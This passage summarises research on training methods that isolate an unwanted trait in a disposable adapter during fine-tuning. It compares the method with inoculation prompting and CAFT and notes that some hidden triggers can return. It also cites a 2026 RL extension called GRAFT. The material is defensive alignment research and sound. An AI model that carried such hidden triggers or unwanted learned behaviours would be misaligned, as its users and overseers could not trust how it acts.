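Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train the adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it while a second adapter learns the task, and finally discard the first. In one test, the training answers were all in enciphered French. Models trained this way learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although their training included no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting failed here because no prompt could make the original model use the cipher.

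Across nine setups, the adapters had a better average trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than either inoculation prompting or CAFT, but the margins of error were wide. The simplest version produced no new hidden triggers in the three setups where Riché and colleagues looked for them. However, it lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, and in versions that kept more of that trait, some of the triggers returned. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its method, GRAFT, trains the disposable adapter alongside the task instead of beforehand.
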